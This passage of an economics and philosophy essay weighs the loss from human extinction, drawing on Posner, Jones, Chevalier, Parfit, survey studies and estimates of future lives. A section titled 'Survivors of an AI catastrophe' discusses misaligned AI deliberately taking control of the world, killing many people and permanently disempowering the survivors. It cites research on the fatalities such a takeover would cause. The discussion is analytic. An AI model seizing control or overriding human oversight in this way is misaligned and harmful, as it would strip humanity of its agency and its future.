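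The cut also makes smaller disasters look worse than extinction. Posner valued an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone. He used $2 million per life for the smaller strike because it was more likely. In a talk that Reason reported, he valued a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million per death plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

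Awkwardly, the cut also means that the probability no longer cancels out of the loss ratio. With today's population and $50,000 per life, the present loss is $415 trillion, or 415 times the value of a $1 trillion company. If the risk rose from just below 1 in a million to just above it, the value of each life would jump a hundredfold and the ratio would jump to 41,500.

Posner used his estimate to judge a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists had considered whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter around it and shrink the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Posner took a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss was

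$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year

Over ten years of operation, with later years discounted at 3 per cent, the cost of the risk comes to about $500 million. Posner valued the accelerator's research at $250 million a year, which over the same period exceeded the cost of the accelerator by $400 million. Subtracting the cost of the risk leaves a net loss of $100 million, so on these figures the accelerator should not run.

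Parson shows that the verdict changes easily. Posner chose the 1-in-10-million probability as a compromise between two safety assessments, one from Brookhaven and one from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The first two columns below use Parson's figures, and the third subtracts the cost of the risk from the $400 million.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of the risk over ten years | Net value of running the accelerator |
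|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $500 million | −$100 million |
| CERN's upper limit on the probability, 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Brookhaven's lowest upper limit, 1 in 500 billion a year | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| Posner's probability with a conventional value of life | $20 billion to $50 billion | −$20 billion to −$50 billion |
| CERN's limit with a conventional value of life | $400 million to $1 billion | 0 to −$600 million |

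The benefits are just as easy to dispute. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the net benefit is roughly zero even before counting the risk. Posner suspected that the benefit might be close to nothing. Parson concludes that such a decision will depend on whether people favour caution or the bold pursuit of knowledge, and that they may use the numbers only to justify a choice they have already made. Slate's *Risky Business*, another review of the book, objects that such questions involve disputed values, which have to be settled through politics instead of by experts.

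These criticisms weaken a verdict on a particular project more than they weaken a loss ratio. Estimates of the probability of a strangelet ranged over several orders of magnitude, but the ratio can be calculated without that probability or the benefits of the research. When the private loss is a company's market value, however, calculating the ratio requires a dollar value for each life, and the choice between $50,000 and several million dollars matters as much as it did for Posner.

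### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

Jones includes the risk of death in the calculation and asks how much a country should spend to reduce it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which by his figures killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output, mainly because people limited their economic activity to avoid infection. If AI poses at least as large a risk, spending on a similar scale could make sense.

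Jones admits that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. His earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that, with an assumed death rate of 0.44 per cent, society would give up 28 per cent of a year's output to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Jones's other starting point is the $100,000 that each American would pay, at a VSL of $10 million, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That payment would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, so he spreads it over time. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, he suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate, before allowing for how well the spending works.

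His model makes that allowance. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

where *V* is the wellbeing from the rest of life and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at the right level when the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar equals the wellbeing gained from a slightly better chance of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into

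*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, and *v* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times average annual American consumption of $56,000, so *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and an elasticity of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so about 1.8 per cent of income should go to safety.

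Posner's method had no equivalent of η. For asteroids and climate change, he divided current spending by the total loss and treated the result as the probability of catastrophe that would justify that spending. Parson objects that a terrible risk may warrant no spending if nothing can reduce it, and that a small sum may be enough if prevention is cheap. Jones's equation accounts for both cases, although the size of η for AI safety is largely guesswork.

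In his main calculation, he assumes a 1 per cent risk, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending equal to one year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or each life is worth $5 million, the best share is 8.3 per cent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 per cent.

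A simpler approximation gives 40 per cent in the main case, instead of 15.8 per cent. It ignores that giving up income becomes more painful as people have less left, and that safety spending brings diminishing returns. Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a risk as large as 1 per cent can therefore badly overstate what people should pay.

Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the removable share of the risk from between none and all of it. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 per cent of output, or about $2.5 trillion a year for the United States. Spending at least 1 per cent of output was justified in about 65 per cent of the simulations, and no spending was justified in 33 per cent.

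The best policy is to spend nothing in some cases where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. In the main calculation, the first dollar of safety spending is worth about three dollars. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would be worth about 30 cents, so the best policy would be to spend nothing. The averages therefore depend heavily on Jones's choice to treat every risk between 0 and 2 per cent as equally likely. Raising the upper limit to 10 per cent brings the average to 20.7 per cent of output and cuts the share of cases with no spending to 12.8 per cent.

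None of these figures counts future generations or people outside the country that pays. Jones calls the calculation selfish. When he adds as many future people as are alive now, each with twice the remaining lifetime wellbeing of a middle-aged American, the main result rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

Jones cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on future generations. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, including nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and estimate that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over a decade. They propose precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. If these cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives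 in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $510 billion goes to Americans already alive. That is still more than the cost. With a 0.5-point cut in the risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak point of the argument is the 0.1-point cut, which they defend as easy to achieve but do not derive from evidence about each precaution.

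Counting only American lives gives a lower loss ratio. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or 3,400 times the value of a $1 trillion company. Even a US government that cared only about Americans would have far more to lose than the company's shareholders.

Jones concludes that a selfish country should spend heavily, but a selfish person or company might not. In his model, the risk depends on total spending. Someone who adds a dollar makes the whole population slightly safer but, if purely selfish, counts only the benefit to themselves. With 340 million people, the benefit to the country is 340 million times the benefit to the person who paid. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that everyone spends the same amount together. He acknowledges that AI labs' actions have huge externalities and leaves open which policies should deal with them.

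### What asteroid spending implies

If people valued preventing extinction at $10 million per life, we might expect governments to spend accordingly on other extinction risks. Chevalier checks this against American spending on asteroid defence. The main project was DART, a NASA mission that crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid in 2022 and changed its path.

Chevalier puts the yearly risk of an asteroid collision that kills Americans on a national scale at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the programme has halved it, which over ten years removes a risk of 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about 4,080 lives saved in expectation. The programme cost roughly $3 billion, so

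$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.75 million per life

For the same purpose, Jones values a life at $7.5 million rather than the usual $10 million, because a person with 40 years to live now will have only 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years. The United States spends on asteroid defence as though an American life were worth a tenth of Jones's figure. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

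Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case adding up VSLs overstates the loss. Or they may care a lot about preventing it but find very small probabilities hard to understand, so they put little pressure on governments to spend more. She reports a 2023 survey in which 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it. That fits the second explanation better, though respondents could call it a priority without having to pay for it.

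The calculation is also only a rough test of how people value preventing extinction in particular. About two fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the rest from ones that NASA associates with a possible collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive. Chevalier also assumes that every dollar bought the same reduction in risk. If the first few billion dollars bought most of the possible reduction, a government that valued each life at $10 million could reasonably stop there, much as Parson argued about cheap prevention. She notes that this assumption and others could raise the implied value, but still thinks that spending is probably low.

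Part of the shortfall may come from the same problem that affects AI developers. Chevalier points out that a country that deflects an asteroid cannot keep the benefit for its own citizens. Other countries can then leave the spending to it. National budgets may therefore be low because governments ignore the benefits to foreigners or hope that somebody else will pay, rather than because anyone places a low value on survival. Chevalier expects these difficulties to be worse for AI, because developing it brings large immediate profits, which a country that holds back may lose to one that does not.

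Taken at face value, a figure of $0.75 million per life would reduce the loss from the deaths of everyone now alive to about $6.2 quadrillion, or 6,200 times the value of a $1 trillion company. The ratio between the value of everyone's lives and the value of one decision-maker's life would stay the same, because the lower figure would apply to both.

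## Parfit's comparison of near-extinction with extinction

Near-extinction would cause almost as large a present loss as extinction, so any large difference between the two must come from the future loss. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this difference is enormous.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) ends with a comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace first and the war that kills everyone last. Parfit asks whether the larger gap is between peace and the 99 per cent war or between the two wars. He expects most people to choose the first, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thinks the gap between the two wars is "very much greater".

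Parfit bases his comparison on how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, civilisation so far would take up about 0.4 seconds, assuming it is 5,000 years old.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would point to all the happy lives that could follow. One of them, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, held that destroying humanity would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world community. For them, extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.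 Parfit expected especially large advances in non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since the 1960s.

### The steps of the argument

Parfit's reasoning takes up less than two pages and leaves some of its steps unstated. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Without a war, humanity would have a very long future.
2. That future would be good overall, because of the happiness in it or because of what people would achieve.
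3. Losing it would be worse than the deaths of nearly everyone now alive.
4. If 1 per cent of people survived a war, they or their descendants would probably rebuild, and most of that future would still come about.
5. If nobody survived, none of it would.

A war that kills 99 per cent of people therefore ends nearly all present lives but leaves most of humanity's future intact. Killing the remaining 1 per cent would add relatively few deaths but would destroy that future.

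Parfit argues for a long future only by noting that the Earth will stay habitable. This makes a long future possible but doesn't show that it is likely, since a species that keeps inventing more powerful weapons might not last another thousand years even on a habitable planet. He later gave a better reason, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. If humanity gets through the next few centuries, its descendants could end the risks to its survival by spreading through the galaxy. Those centuries would still be dangerous, so the future loss has to be an average over long futures and short ones.

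People disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss. The argument from achievements partly avoids that dispute, since someone can think it terrible for science to stop forever without thinking that each extra happy person improves the world. Parfit did not say at the time which group he belonged to. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude from his later writings that he gave more importance to something like the achievements.

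Parfit never mentions the survivors rebuilding civilisation. A summary in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* adds the assumption that the surviving 1 per cent eventually restore it to an equivalent level. The argument depends on some such assumption, because if the survivors never recovered, the long future would be lost, as it would be in extinction.

### How likely recovery has to be

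Let *N* be the present loss if everyone dies, *F* the future loss, and *r* the recovery chance. Suppose that a rebuilt civilisation would have just as good a future as one that never collapsed. Measured against peace, the expected losses are:

War that kills 99 per cent: 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*

War that kills everyone: *N* + *F*

The gap between the two wars is the difference between these losses:

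(*N* + *F*) − (0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*) = 0.01*N* + *rF*

Parfit is right about which gap is larger if 0.01*N* + *rF* exceeds 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*. Collecting the terms gives

(2*r* − 1)*F* > 0.98*N*

If recovery is certain, *F* only has to exceed 0.98*N*. If the chance of recovery is 90 per cent, *F* must exceed about 1.2*N*. If the chance is one half or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative, and the ordering fails no matter how much the future is worth. This is because the 99 per cent war already destroys at least half of the expected future, along with nearly everyone alive, so the second war cannot add a larger loss.

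| Recovery chance | *F* must exceed | Most that the gap between the wars can be, as a multiple of the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98*N* | No limit |
| 99% | 1.0*N* | 99 |
| 90% | 1.2*N* | 9 |
| 75% | 2.0*N* | 3 |
| 60% | 4.9*N* | 1.5 |
| 50% or less | Impossible | Below or equal to 1 |

The last column matters because Parfit claimed that the gap between the wars is very much greater, not just greater. As *F* grows, the deaths become negligible and the ratio of the two gaps approaches *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). At a recovery chance of 90 per cent, the ratio stays below 9 even if the future lasts trillions of years. For the gap between the wars to be 100 times as large, the recovery chance would have to be a little over 99 per cent. Parfit's wording therefore suits someone who is nearly sure that the survivors would recover.

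The loss from extinction is *N* + *F*, whatever the chance of recovery from near-extinction. But anyone who accepts Parfit's ordering must think that *F* is at least 0.98*N*, so that extinction is at least 1.98 times as bad as the deaths alone. For a company worth $1 trillion, that raises the loss ratio from 83,000 to at least 164,000. Parfit plainly had something much larger in mind, but the ordering alone doesn't establish how much larger. Rejecting the ordering doesn't imply that the future is worth little. Someone who thinks the future is worth a million times as much as all present lives should still reject the ordering if they think survivors would have only a 40 per cent chance of recovering.

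Survivors might also recover only part of what they lost, which the formula can allow for if *r* stands for the share of the future's value they can expect to regain. A slow recovery would barely lower *r*, since a delay of a thousand years is a millionth of a billion-year future, but a permanently worse future could lower it a lot. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine survivors who shelter through a long winter and inherit a ruined planet, where for millions of years people lead lives barely worth living. On their reading of Parfit's later theory, no number of such lives makes up for the loss of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship. On this view, the war that ruins the planet is a greater loss than the later extinction of the people living on it.

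A rebuilt civilisation would also have to face the dangers of powerful technology again. If humanity now has an 80 per cent chance of getting through them and a rebuilt civilisation would have a 40 per cent chance, near-extinction would halve humanity's expected future even if rebuilding were certain, and Parfit's ordering would fail.

A decision-maker who cares only about their own life would compare the two gaps very differently. They have a 99 per cent chance of dying in the smaller catastrophe and would certainly die in the larger one, so the difference between the two is worth a hundredth of a life to them. If, for illustration, *F* equals *N* and the recovery chance is 90 per cent, the same difference is worth 0.01*N* + 0.9*N* to the world, or about 7.6 billion lives. That is about 755 billion times what it is worth to the decision-maker, while the loss ratio for extinction as a whole,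 on the same assumptions, is 16.6 billion. A self-interested developer would therefore have especially little reason to pay for precautions that only ensure some people survive, such as remote refuges, unless it expected to have a place in one.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people today would leave about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. To recover, the survivors would first have to avoid dying out, and then restore something like an industrial civilisation. Researchers have much more to say about the first.

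The most detailed attempt is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, which works through three cases. She thinks humanity would be exceedingly unlikely to die out within about a generation if half of all people died but the roads, buildings and climate were unharmed. She thinks extinction would still be very unlikely if 90 per cent died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Parfit's war would leave about a thousand times as many survivors as the upper end of that range.

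Survivors would start with the food and goods that others left behind, which Rodriguez expects to last some of them one to ten years. In that time they could learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already and have many of the necessary skills. Repopulating the Earth might take as few as 100 to 1,000 people, and even a smaller group would not be certain to die out. Rodriguez cites research that traces the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

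Her most useful argument concerns the number of separate groups. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. The result depends heavily on the size of the groups. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each still has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would do so badly. She also accepts that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A drought in one region would spare groups elsewhere, but a worldwide failure of sunlight or a disease that spreads between groups might not.

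As evidence on the other side, Rodriguez describes several expeditions of fit, well-supplied European explorers who died because they did not know how to live where they were stranded. All of the Franklin expedition's more than 100 men slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. Most city dwellers would be in a similar position. But for humanity to survive, only some groups need to include people who know how to live where they are.

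Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, and she based one section on five to ten hours of research using popular books, newspaper articles and expert interviews. She leaves out permanent technological stagnation, lasting tyranny and a second catastrophe. Her conclusions therefore support a high chance that some people would survive, but recovery could be less likely than survival.

Evidence about rebuilding is much weaker, because no global industrial civilisation has collapsed. Many regional societies have collapsed, and some never recovered, but people elsewhere carried on and could trade with the survivors or resettle their land. Survivors of a modern collapse would have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked, including libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. But they would have less coal and oil within easy reach, because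 earlier generations had already burned much of it.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, but it cannot show how likely recovery from a collapse is, because every collapse in the model ends in some kind of recovery. A collapse happens when resources run out or a random disaster strikes. After a delay, the survivors get back a fraction of the original resources and start growing again. The results depend most on this fraction and on how fast people use up resources. The researchers chose the fractions and delays to fit each imagined society, and they state that the values do not come from observation.

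It does show how limited a recovery can be. In a scenario called "Wild West", a competitive and fragmented society starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year. If no random disaster comes first, it collapses after about 467 years. It then stays dormant for 70 years and regains only 70 units, enough for about 47 years before the next collapse. From then on it spends more time collapsed than active. Such a society has survivors and recovers repeatedly, but it would have little of the future Parfit had in mind.

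The published work therefore gives no figure for the chance of recovery. After a nuclear war that left tens of millions alive, a chance above one half seems reasonable, since survival is likely and the survivors would have a very long time to try again. If Parfit's "very much greater" means a hundredfold gap, the chance would have to be above 99 per cent, which goes well beyond the evidence.

### Survivors of an AI catastrophe

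The survivors in Parfit's comparison can rebuild because a nuclear war ends. If an AI system deliberately took control of the world, it would still be there afterwards, and the survivors could recover only if it let them or stopped working.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive a takeover by misaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects it to kill a large fraction of people but thinks extinction is unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they would probably not die just as a side effect of rapid industrial growth. If he is right, an AI catastrophe like Parfit's 99 per cent war is the least likely kind. Both call the subject highly speculative.

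Research on specific threats suggests that some people would survive. The research organisation RAND examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate in a 2025 study quoted by The Sociable, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. RAND concluded that none of these would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody was trying to cause it, and that even then they would face significant obstacles. Combining several methods would make extinction more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances.

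Survival is a poor guide to the future loss, however, because the survivors of a takeover could be permanently disempowered, even if they were prosperous. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that some people survive, a 30 per cent chance that the AI system then leaves them free or breaks down, and an 80 per cent chance that free survivors rebuild. The recovery chance is

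0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.23

That is well below one half, so Parfit's ordering fails even though survival is almost certain. Nearly all of the difference between this result and a more hopeful one comes from the middle figure, for which there is no historical evidence.

The survivors' prospects therefore depend on what caused the catastrophe. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a disease that killed 99 per cent of people, there might not be a hostile AI system left to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Their prospects might resemble those after a nuclear war. An AI system that depended on human-run power stations and chip factories might also fail when they did.

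These differences change how much harm a near-extinction does. Suppose that *F* is ten times *N*, again an invented figure, so that the loss from extinction is 11*N*. The expected loss from a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people is then about 2*N* if the recovery chance is 90 per cent, and about 10*N* if it is 10 per cent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, which covers both of Parfit's wars. Treating the two alike makes little difference if the survivors could never recover, but it overstates the expected loss from near-extinction more than fivefold if the recovery chance is 90 per cent.

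Greenblatt thinks people should rarely act differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90 per cent rather than 10 per cent. This is easier to accept for someone who thinks humanity would lose its future in a takeover anyway. Someone who counts only present deaths would care a good deal whether 25 per cent or 90 per cent of people died, a difference of more than five billion lives.

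### How the public compares the outcomes

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent dying and 100 per cent dying. Those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

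In the main study, the researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group read only the outcomes. A second group read a version in which the victims were zebras. A third read about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them, and a fourth read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. The fifth group read a utopian version, in which survivors would eventually recover and humanity would then live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave only the control and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, whom they recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media groups.

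| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term effects stressed | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected. This excluded about a sixth of the British control group and a third of the Oxford control group. The American result for sterilisation was not statistically distinguishable from the control result, so the evidence for that effect is mixed. In the group focused on existential risk, only 28 people answered the control version and 37 the utopian one.

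Schubert and colleagues conclude that, without prompting, people think mainly of the victims and tend to neglect the long-term consequences. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers therefore doubt that the control answers represent anyone's considered view. But the reminder about the long term could equally have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and half of the British group who received it still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

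The recovery condition suggests another explanation for the control result. With 80 per cent of people dying, it becomes

(2*r* − 1)*F* > 0.6*N*

The control group read nothing about whether the survivors would recover. Participants who thought recovery was as likely as not would be right to deny that extinction is uniquely bad, however much they valued the future. The answers therefore cannot show whether the 77 per cent of British participants who disagreed with Parfit placed little value on the future or doubted that the survivors would recover.

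In the utopian version, participants read that humanity recovers, which removes that uncertainty and sets *r* to 1. Anyone who finds extinction uniquely bad must then value the lost future at more than 0.6*N*. About three quarters of the British participants and two thirds of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad when the future lost was very long and free of war and sadness. The rest either valued even that future at less than 60 per cent of present lives or were not weighing the outcomes in this way.

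Schubert and colleagues attribute the rise from 50 to 77 per cent between the reminder and the utopian future to how good that future was. But some of the rise may come from greater confidence in recovery, because the reminder presented recovery only as possible, while the utopian text presented it as a fact. A version with certain recovery and an ordinary future would have separated the two effects.

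The sterilisation version is informative because it involves no immediate deaths. Someone who opposed extinction mainly for the sake of the future should find universal sterility far worse than sterility for 80 per cent. Yet more than half of the British participants, and over 70 per cent of the Americans, saw a greater difference between nobody and 80 per cent becoming sterile than between 80 per cent and everyone. Many may see infertility as a severe harm to people now alive, in which case the present loss is still large.

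### How much people would spend on prevention

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of people said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent called it good. The reasons that Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad included the pain of those who died, the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. The last two are close to Parfit's concerns.

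In an American sample asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Much of the apparent support for making it the top priority therefore disappears when people compare it with other issues.

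Participants ranked preventing extinction low even though they did not think extinction extremely unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. But they thought the chance would have to reach 30 per cent and 40 per cent respectively before prevention should come first. Thresholds that high are hard to reconcile with Parfit's view of the stakes.

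Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but did not change their priorities. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell to 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training. The researchers suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, although people may have failed to apply the lesson to extinction. The researchers also did not closely study how strongly people favour those already alive, a preference that could explain the low ranking.

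One result comes close to a price. The median participant in a sample of 185 Americans thought that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. With world output at $126.3 trillion, that is about $13.9 trillion a year. If we combine it with the median estimate of a 5 per cent chance over a century, or about 0.05 per cent a year, and assume that the money would remove the risk entirely, the spending is worthwhile if extinction costs at least

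$13.9 trillion ÷ 0.0005 ≈ $28 quadrillion

This figure falls between the $13 quadrillion and $83 quadrillion estimates for the deaths of everyone now alive. If the money removed only half of the risk, the loss would have to be at least $56 quadrillion to justify the spending. Losses could reach either figure without counting future generations, so people could support this much spending purely to protect themselves and others alive today.

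The calculation is fragile because it combines two medians that may come from different people, and because nobody in the survey had to pay anything. The same participants guessed that the world already spends 2 per cent of its income on preventing extinction, about $2.5 trillion a year, which suggests they had little sense of the sums involved. Coleman and colleagues also collected this answer in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and their latest survey is from March 2024.

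Even a careful survey could measure only how much avoiding extinction is worth to people alive today. If future lives count for their own sake, the future loss depends on how many there would be and how good they would be.

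## How many future lives extinction would prevent

The number of future lives extinction would prevent is roughly the number of births per year multiplied by the number of years humanity could otherwise expect to survive. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for another 1,000 years, extinction now would prevent about 130 billion lives.

### Expected survival

Nobody knows how long humanity would last, but the expected time is easy to calculate if the yearly chance of extinction from all other causes stays constant. Call that chance *q*. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *q*, two years with probability (1 − *q*)^2, and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of further years:

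(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)^2 + (1 − *q*)^3 + … = (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* ≈ 1 ÷ *q*

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, long enough for 130 billion future lives, or about 16 for each person now alive. At a risk of 1 in a million a year, it would last a million years on average, long enough for 130 trillion lives, or about 16,000 per person. Whether a future life counts as much as a present one is a moral question. If it does, the loss ratio for a company worth $1 trillion would rise from 83,000 to 1.4 million at the higher risk and 1.3 billion at the lower risk.

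These are averages, and most futures would be shorter. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity has an even chance of dying out within about 700 years, but a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years or more.

Other possible causes of extinction include nuclear war, pandemics and AI systems built by other companies. If one company's system kills everyone in 2030, and a rival's system would otherwise have done so in 2031, the first system prevents one year of births and takes one year of life from everyone alive. A developer who expects someone else to cause extinction soon anyway will therefore estimate a much smaller loss from its own system.

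A positive discount rate greatly reduces the total. At 1 per cent a year, an endless future with 130 million births a year would count as only 13 billion lives.

### Published estimates

The astronomer Carl Sagan made an early estimate during the Cold War. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, assumed a static population, lives of about 100 years and a further ten million years of survival, which he took as typical for a successful species. With the roughly 5 billion people that his total implies,

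5 billion × (10 million ÷ 100) = 500 trillion lives

Sagan estimated that a war that killed everyone would be a million times as bad as one that killed several hundred million people. He was answering those who thought it would be only about ten times as bad.

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) assumes that if humanity avoids the preventable dangers of this century, it will last as long as *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that survived for about 1.8 million years. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so they would have about 1.6 million left. At 130 million births a year, that comes to 208 trillion future lives.

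In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for another billion years, basing the duration on how long the planet will remain habitable. If each person lives 100 years, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. His assumed population is cautious, at about an eighth of today's, but his assumed duration is 100 times Sagan's. Bostrom first presents 10^16 as the number of lives that could exist, then treats it as a minimum for the expected loss. That follows only if humanity is very likely to survive for most of that time, or if the larger futures he also considers raise the expected number enough.

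Larger estimates of future lives assume that humanity settles space. Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of biological human life in the reachable universe. If most future minds ran on computers, his lower bound is 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates how many future lives there will be on average, rather than how many there could be. Newberry starts with natural extinction risks. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a 1-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years they have, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Research he cites suggests it is probably below 1 in 87,000. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and mass extinctions happen only once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry assumes humans will last another million years,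 with 11 billion lives per century, which gives about 100 trillion future lives.

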